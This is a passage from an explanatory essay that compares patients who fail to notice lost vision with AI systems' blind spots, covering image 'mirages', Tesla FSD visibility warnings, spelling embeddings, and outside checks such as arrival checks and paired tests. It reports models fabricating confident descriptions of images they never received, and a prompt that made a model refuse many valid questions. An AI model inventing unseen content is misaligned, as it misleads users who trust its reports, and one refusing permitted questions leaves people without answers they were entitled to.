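Denial could be a defence against unbearable news, a view that dominated for about three decades from the 1950s. Its supporters point out that some patients act as if they know the truth. *Anton's syndrome due to cerebrovascular disease* (Maddula, Lutton and Keegan, 2009) describes an 83-year-old woman who denied being blind and confidently gave a wrong description of her doctor's tie, but felt for her cutlery at meals and accepted help with eating. Other patients admit a disability when the doctor asks about it in the third person.

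Such behaviour doesn't prove that patients are hiding knowledge from themselves, because people can adapt to a loss without forming a belief about it. Those with hemianopia, for example, may begin to turn their heads more without knowing why. Most patients with hemianopia or eye disease also accept the loss once they see objective evidence, which would be hard to explain if they were denying it to protect themselves.

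Another objection is that paralysis should be equally distressing on either side of the body. Reported rates of unawareness are 28% to 85% after strokes in the right half of the brain, which paralyse the left side of the body, and 0% to 17% after strokes in the left half. Strokes in the left half often damage language, so doctors may miss some patients who can't describe what they believe. But studies that briefly anaesthetised one half of the brain at a time confirmed the difference.

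Gainotti still defends a role for motivation. He favours the idea that damage to the right half of the brain can disrupt the control of emotion, leaving patients unable to tolerate the distress of knowing about their disability. He cites a man who became more aware of his paralysis when he watched himself on video, but found this so upsetting that he tried to avoid further sessions. His reaction shows that awareness can be painful, but not that a wish to avoid pain caused his unawareness. In other experiments, critical comments such as "This is wrong" improved patients' awareness, while praise did not. If the patients had been defending themselves against bad news, one might expect criticism to have strengthened their denial.

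No single theory covers all the patients. Levine's proposal, combined with a missing or failed comparison, explains most unnoticed loss of vision. When patients deny paralysis or total blindness despite repeated evidence, their denial needs a further explanation, such as trouble updating beliefs, and motivation may contribute in some of them.

### Patients, models and detectors

The next table pairs each condition with the most similar gap in an AI system. The last column shows how an OOD detector would probably respond to that gap.

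| Condition in people | Closest gap in a model | Main difference | OOD detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of half the visual field | Merged inputs, if the code is the same whatever the lost half contains; absent input, if that half never arrives | The patient once saw the whole field and can look around | No alarm if what remains looks like an ordinary picture; probably an alarm if the lost half arrives as solid black |
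| Neglect | Unused input | Neglect affects one side of space and changes with attention | No alarm, because the picture is ordinary |
| Anton syndrome | Absent input followed by a mirage | Most people with this kind of blindness know that they are blind, while mirages are common in models with no damage | No alarm if it reads only the question; probably an alarm if it reads pictures and receives a black one |

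Suppose a car approaches from the left while someone with left hemianopia looks straight ahead. If none of the signal from that side gets through, the rest of the brain receives the same input whether the car is there or not. The person therefore cannot work out from that input that the car is there, just as a detector that receives identical codes for two pictures cannot tell them apart.

The patient can still discover that half of the view is missing and move their eyes to bring the car into the working half. Howard and Rowe describe how people improve at this with practice. At first they search the blind side in small steps. Later they deliberately overshoot with one large eye movement, so that the target lands in the half they can see. A model that receives a single picture cannot do this, although a model with a zoom tool and access to the original file can do a limited version of it.

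If a program cuts off the left half of a street photo, a detector might miss the loss because the result is just a narrower street photo. Blacking out the left half would make the picture unusual, which a detector could respond to. Hemianopia is more like the cut photo, since patients don't see a black area.

In neglect, as with unused input, information enters the system but is missing from what the person or model reports. The woman who avoided the burning house is roughly comparable to the models for which a black frame changed the probabilities of the reply but not how confident it seemed. An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector does not help here, because a sheet of bells is an ordinary picture even when a patient or model ignores half of it.

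Mirages resemble Anton syndrome more in appearance than in cause. The man who saw a white coat instead of scissors and the model that describes a lesion in a missing photo both give a specific, plausible and false account. But the man had lost much of his brain tissue, and most people with similar damage to their visual areas do not react as he did, whereas mirages were common in leading models that were undamaged.

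### Which parallels explain something

A parallel between patients and machines is useful if the same cause produces the failure in both, because a remedy for one may then suggest a remedy for the other. The most useful parallel is that a check can fail when it depends on the thing it is supposed to check. If a stroke removes both a person's sight and their ability to imagine seeing, comparing the two reveals nothing wrong. Similarly, if a network gives dogs the same features as cats, a detector that uses those features cannot tell them apart. In both cases, the remedy is a check that does not depend on the damaged part, such as a clinician's map of the visual field or a detector that uses a second encoder. This logic is certain for machines but remains a plausible hypothesis about some patients.

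Levine's proposal also applies to both people and machines. A person or a program needs some reason to expect an input in order to notice that it is missing. A patient can get that reason from memory, and a chatbot can get it from a user's mention of "this photo" or from a record of the upload. The comparison explains why neither notices a gap automatically, but not why a model that could easily notice the missing picture describes one anyway.

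Slow diseases suggest a third parallel. Michel and colleagues propose that people with glaucoma or macular degeneration gradually come to expect poor vision, so their expectations always match what they see. The same could happen to a detector that engineers keep updating. Suppose a camera's lens clouds over and its pictures lose 1% of their brightness each week. An alarm that fires when brightness falls 10% below the average of the previous four weeks will never go off, because brightness stays only 2% to 3% below that average. After a year, the pictures have lost about 41% of their brightness. With the first week's average as a fixed baseline, the alarm would have gone off in the eleventh week.

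Neglect is a weaker guide. Cues can help patients notice the neglected side, and Veikherman and colleagues corrected some errors by increasing a model's attention to the relevant object. Both results suggest that directing attention can help make use of information that would otherwise go unused, but a model's "attention" resembles human attention only loosely. A better test would look for something like extinction. Researchers could show a model an object alone and then beside a competing object, and check whether the model stops mentioning the first object while a probe can still detect it. If the competing object had no such effect, the comparison with neglect would do little more than describe the model's failure.

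The comparison between mirages and Anton syndrome describes the behaviour well but explains little of it. Training is a simpler explanation for a model's habit of answering, and a little more training can largely change that habit. Anton syndrome, by contrast, has no established specific treatment, as Ferreira and colleagues note. Motivated denial explains even less, because training accounts for the model's answers without a wish to avoid bad news.

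Patients with Anton syndrome often become aware of their blindness over days or weeks, as vision returns or mistakes accumulate. A model's weights, by contrast, normally stay fixed while people use it, so when one user points out a mirage, the model does not become less likely to produce one for other users. Developers have to collect such failures and train the model on them.

An encoder that could never make a distinction is more like a person born colour-blind than a patient who has lost the ability to make it. In the 1790s the English chemist John Dalton noticed that a pink geranium looked blue to him by day but red by candlelight. His friends saw no such dramatic change, but his brother did. Dalton had no memory of normal colour vision, and he had reached his mid-twenties without realising how different his own was. He discovered the difference because a change of light altered what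 he saw, and because other people could tell him what they saw.

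## Checks that find a gap from outside

Dalton needed a change of light and other people's reports to discover his colour blindness. Finding out what an AI system's encoder has lost also requires outside information. Probes and out-of-distribution detectors usually work from the system's own codes, so they can't supply that information. The table lists five kinds of check that provide it.

| Check | Source of its information | Gaps it can reveal | Main cost |
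|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival check | The software that delivers the input | Absent input | A few lines of code |
| Second encoder or sensor | Another measurement of the same thing | Merged inputs, and recoded input if it receives letters | Hardware or computing time |
| Action | A new view, a program's output or an altered input | All four, depending on the action | Extra runs for each question |
| Told self-knowledge | The developers | Known cases of merged or recoded input | Needless caution |
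| Planned pairs | A tester who knows the right answers | All four, without showing which | Labour before release |

### Did the input arrive?

A program that handles uploads can count the images a user attached and the images in the request it is about to send to the model. If the user attached one and the request contains none, the program can stop and ask for the file again, or tell the model that the image did not load. Because the program only compares two counts, it should almost never raise a false alarm.

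The program has to report what reached the model, not just what the user attached. In Asadi and colleagues' experiments, the line "Number of attachments: 1" made models more likely to describe images they had never received.

Cameras need a slightly more elaborate check. If each frame carries a serial number and a timestamp, software can detect late frames or a frozen camera that keeps sending the same frame. It can also test whether all the pixels in a frame have the same value, which would catch the black frames for which Molmo2-4B nearly always invented an answer.

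A camera frame taken in fog passes all these tests. It arrives on time and its pixels vary, but it may look nearly the same whether or not a stopped car is 80 metres ahead. This is a case of merged inputs, so the software has to judge whether the camera could have recorded a car at all. If it could not, a picture of an empty road is no better evidence that the road is clear than getting no data from a failed sensor.

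### Tesla's warnings about poor visibility

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers and brakes while the driver watches the road and stays ready to take over. In mid-2021 Tesla began switching from cameras and radar to cameras alone. It also introduced a degradation detection system, which is meant to recognise when conditions impair the cameras and warn the driver. In October 2024 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, began investigating how FSD performs in poor visibility.

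In March 2026 NHTSA moved its investigation of Tesla's FSD software to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage that covers an estimated 3.2 million vehicles. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (NHTSA, 2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the software failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no warning until immediately before impact. Tesla's responses to the agency revealed more crashes of this kind, in which FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

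Glare can hide every trace of a car, but it usually leaves a washed-out area in the picture. Warning software can therefore respond to the glare even when no software could find the car.

The crashes show that the warnings can fail, but not how often. NHTSA selected only crashes that happened in poor visibility, so they exclude drives on which a warning came in time. Tesla also described limits in its data and labelling that prevented it from identifying all such crashes consistently, which NHTSA believes could have led to under-reporting.

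Tesla began developing an update to the warning software on June 28, 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash of November 2023. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it.

In July 2026 NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests for information. *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asks which low-visibility conditions the system cannot recognise, how long it takes to recognise the others, and how much longer it takes to alert the driver. At 110 kilometres an hour, a car covers about 30 metres a second, so a correct warning can still come too late.

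A warning can also fail to get the driver's attention. In 2024 Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. NHTSA wants to know why, and whether Tesla studied the effect on drivers' ability to respond.

Another request concerns Tesla's changes to reduce false alarms and unnecessary braking in poor visibility, and whether they made the system miss more real hazards. It is hard to reduce false alarms without missing more hazards. Suppose poor visibility impairs the cameras in one of every 1,000 minutes of driving. A detector that catches 95% of those minutes and gives a false alarm in 1% of the others will produce about ten false warnings for each correct one, and drivers may learn to ignore the warnings. If engineers raise the detector's threshold until false alarms fall to 0.01%, most warnings will be correct, but it might then catch only 60% of the minutes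 when the cameras are impaired.

Tesla's answers were due on August 12, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to September 23 for eight of the requests, including those about driver alerts and false alarms. As of early December 2026, the agency had not announced a recall or the end of the investigation. It is also analysing six more recent incidents that may be related.

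A smaller case involved Actually Smart Summon, a feature that drives a Tesla across a car park to its owner. According to *Tesla 'Actually Smart Summon' Crash Investigation Closed*, two cars with blocked cameras hit parked vehicles in snowy car parks. The users could see the obstructed view in the phone app but did not stop the cars. Tesla then released updates to help the software detect more cameras blocked by snow or condensation. The last of six updates, in November 2025, added detections from a separate neural network, Electrek reports. A separate network may find objects that the first one missed, but if it uses the same cameras, it cannot find a car hidden by snow on the lens.

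### When a second encoder helps

Suppose an encoder merges 100 of 1,000 test pairs, giving both pictures in each of those pairs the same code. A second encoder also merges 100. If the two sets of merged pairs don't overlap, a system with both encoders can distinguish all 1,000 pairs. If they overlap by chance alone, about 10 pairs remain merged. If both encoders merge the same 100, adding the second doesn't separate any of them.

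The proof is the same as for one encoder. If f(x) = f(x′) and g(x) = g(x′), then

(f(x), g(x)) = (f(x′), g(x′))

and any detector that receives both codes must treat x and x′ alike.

Sensors can also share a weakness without being completely blind to the same things. Imagine a camera system that misses 2% of stopped cars in clear air and 82% in dense fog, where one stopped car in ten is in fog. Overall, it misses 10%. An engineer who installs two such cameras might expect both to miss only 1% (10% × 10%). But even if their errors are independent within each kind of weather, the share that both miss is

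0.9 × 0.02² + 0.1 × 0.82² = 0.068

or 6.8%. Pairing one camera with a radar unit that misses 10% of stopped cars whatever the weather would reduce the share to 1%.

Shared weaknesses also make agreement misleading. If there is a 10% chance of a stopped car ahead and neither camera ever gives a false alarm, an engineer who assumes independent errors will calculate that the chance falls to 0.1% when both cameras detect nothing. In fog, however, the chance is actually 7%.

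Luo and colleagues' test of missing parts suggests that current models share many of their weaknesses. The worst of the nine models missed the absent part in about 60% of 452 pictures. If all nine had been that bad and their errors had been independent, they would all have missed it in about five pictures, but they all missed it in 73. Because some pictures are harder than others, polling several similar models gives less protection than their individual error rates suggest.

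Encoders trained differently are more likely to have different weaknesses. This may be why adding DINOv2, which learned from pictures without captions, helped LLaVA more than giving its original encoder sharper pictures.

A second sensor might also reduce false alarms. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) covers 25,900 reports of cars slowing suddenly when drivers saw nothing ahead, among 695,000 Teslas from model years 2021 and 2022. Drivers typically reported losing 10 to 20 miles an hour within one to three seconds, often on sunny roads with shadows. Some of Tesla's data matched the timing of its move from radar and cameras to cameras alone, but this is only suggestive, because complaints to the agency also coincided with publicity about the problem. The agency identified no collisions and closed the case in June 2026, after reports had fallen to 19 in 2025 and three so far in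 2026. Tesla had released software updates in early 2022, so restoring radar was evidently not the only way to reduce the problem.

### Giving a model the letters

For text, an alternative encoder could receive letters directly, as byte-level models do by reading one byte at a time. These models don't need to learn how each token is spelled, but "strawberry" takes ten positions instead of three. In a standard model, the work of comparing positions grows with the square of their number, so it rises about elevenfold for this word. Rabe, Clymo and Dong (2026) note in *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* that byte-level models can match or beat token-based ones trained on the same data, but need much more computation.

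Their own method keeps the tokens and adds the spelling to each token's embedding. The model learns one embedding for each of the 256 possible bytes. For a given token, it takes the embeddings of the first 16 bytes, rotates each by an amount that depends on its position, and adds them up. Without the rotation, "bat" and "tab" would get the same sum. The result is

new embedding = ½ [ token embedding + (1/α) Σᵢ rotate(byte embeddingᵢ, i) ]

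where the constant α keeps the two parts about equal in size.

Rabe and colleagues trained models of several sizes with and without the change, on the same text in the same order. They tested the largest pair, with about 800 million parameters each, on words of 4 to 10 letters.

| Task | Ordinary embeddings | With spelling added |
|---|---|---|
| Count a letter | 12.6% | 27.4% |
| Name the letter at a given position | 10.3% | 16.2% |
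| Write the word backwards | 0% | 0% |

Counting accuracy more than doubled, but the better model was still wrong nearly three times out of four. Both models usually wrote the word forwards when asked to reverse it. Giving a model the letters is not enough to teach it how to use them, although much larger models might use them better.

The method adds few parameters and also made the models slightly better at predicting ordinary text, by about as much as 8% more computing would have. It might also help with glitch tokens, whose own embeddings become nearly identical because training rarely changes them. The added byte embeddings would still differ. Rabe and colleagues did not test this, and the 16-byte limit would cut off the end of a long token such as "SolidGoldMagikarp", which has 17 letters.

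### Checks that require the system to act

A language model that can run code doesn't need to know how its tokens are spelled, because a one-line program receives characters and can count the r's in "strawberry" exactly. Code can also recover some information that an encoder discards. For example, Claude receives none of a photo's metadata, but a program with access to the original file can read the date the photo was taken.

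The weak point is the step where the model passes text to the program. Tang and colleagues found that models could not correctly repeat roughly 7% to 10% of the tokens in their vocabularies. If a model retypes an unusual name incorrectly, the program will return an exact count for the wrong name. Developers can avoid this by having the program read the name directly from the user's message.

Spelling the word out needs no other software, but the model still has to write the letters correctly. Zooming in on a picture works only when the original file contains the missing detail, and searching the whole picture at high magnification can take 100 times as much computation as processing it once.

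A program can also change the input and check whether the answer changes as it should. If a user asks which way a dog is facing, the program can send the photo and its mirror image in separate requests. A model that answers "left" both times must be wrong once, so the program can flag the problem without knowing the right answer. This works whether the photo never reached the model, the encoder merged the two directions, or the model ignored an encoding that distinguished them.

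Guessing can hide the problem. If a model guesses independently each time, answering "left" with probability p whatever the picture shows, it gives different answers to the two pictures with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most 50%. Its chance of passing five such tests in a row is at most about 3%. But most chatbots tend to repeat the same guess, which makes the problem easier to detect.

The test takes at least twice as much computation, and it can raise false alarms. A dog facing the camera has no left or right direction to reverse, and a mirrored shop sign may become harder to read. Replacing the photo with a blank one is easier to automate, but an unchanged answer is then weaker evidence of a gap, because the real photo may have confirmed what was already the most likely answer.

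### Telling a model about its weaknesses

A model can choose a better method only if something prompts it to. In the spring of 2025, Anthropic did this for counting in Claude's system prompt, the standing instructions a company places before every conversation. According to the text reproduced in *Claude's System Prompt* (2025), when someone asked for a count of words, letters or characters, Claude was to think step by step and count explicitly "by assigning a number to each" before answering. For "strawberry", this means writing s1, t2, r3 and so on, which puts the r's at 3, 8 and 9.

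Anthropic publishes these prompts for its website and mobile apps. Its *System prompts* notes that updates to them do not apply to the API developers use to access Claude. A developer who wants the model to follow such an instruction through the API has to supply it.

Claude 4's system prompt, released in May 2025, no longer included the counting instruction. *Comparing System Prompts Across Claude Versions* (2025) infers that Anthropic had trained the habit into the model, making the reminder unnecessary. That is plausible, but the missing text alone doesn't prove it. Willison's *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt* (2025) suggests reading system prompts as lists of things models did before someone told them not to. If so, the prompt mostly covers weaknesses people have already noticed.

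Direct evidence that the instruction improved Claude's counting is hard to find. The best support is indirect, from reasoning models that did much better on letter tasks after breaking words into characters.

Instructions about pictures have had mixed effects in tests. Telling Qwen3-VL-8B to inspect pictures carefully helped it notice missing parts but also led to more false alarms. Telling leading models to rely on visual evidence made them invent more when no image was present.

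Ahmed and colleagues told Qwen2.5-VL-7B to abstain if it lacked evidence. This prevented most mirages but made the model refuse many questions that came with valid pictures. If 20 of every 1,000 questions came with a blank or wrong picture, the instruction would prevent about 8 mirages and cause about 350 extra refusals. An arrival check would cause almost no refusals, but it would not detect an X-ray from the wrong patient.

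Developers can also train a model to know when to decline, as OpenAI did with missing charts and Ahmed and colleagues did with TIDE. Whether this knowledge comes from training or a prompt, it describes a general weakness, not the current input.

### Pairs that differ in one feature

A tester can check whether a system can perceive a particular feature by using pairs of inputs that differ only in that feature. For traffic lights, each pair might show the same junction with a red light and with a green one. The system passes a pair only if it answers correctly for both pictures, as in the MMVP benchmark.

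If the system passes every pair, the number of pairs limits how high its true failure rate could be. With a failure rate of p, the chance of passing n independent pairs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. No failures in 300 pairs means, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is at most about 1%. A system with a higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of passing them all. With 30 pairs the limit is about 10%, and showing that a system fails less than once in a million pairs would take about three million. A single failure in 300 raises the limit from 1% to about 1.6%.

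Lucky guesses raise the limit slightly, because a system that receives identical codes for both pictures can still pass a pair up to 25% of the time. It therefore fails at least 75% of such pairs, so a failure rate of at most 1% means the system cannot detect the difference in at most about 1.3% of pairs.

The pairs must also be independent and resemble the inputs the system will receive in use. Suppose a tester takes 30 pairs of photos at each of ten junctions, and the system passes either all or none of the pairs from each junction. The 300 pairs then provide only as much evidence as ten, and the limit is 26%, not 1%. Even a large number of photos taken on clear days reveals little about how the system performs in fog.

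Pairs can expose all four kinds of gap, but a failed pair doesn't show what caused the failure. To find the cause, the tester can check whether the picture arrived, try a closer crop or use a probe. Most of the work is in making and checking the pairs. The test takes place before release, so it causes no false alarms for users, but a mislabelled pair can make a good system look faulty.

The most serious limit is that someone must think of a feature before testing for it. Passing a test on 300 pairs of red and green lights is no evidence that a system can distinguish a left arrow from a right one. Testing 20 features separately, with 300 pairs each, takes 6,000 pairs. Testing all 190 combinations of two features, such as a red light in glare, takes another 57,000.

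Searches like the one for CLIP-blind pairs can suggest features that testers have overlooked, but they can't find differences that both of the encoders being compared lose. Accidents can also suggest overlooked features. In its July letter, NHTSA asks Tesla how many examples of fog, glare and airborne dust the company used to train and test its warning software. The agency chose those conditions because they matched crashes that had already happened.
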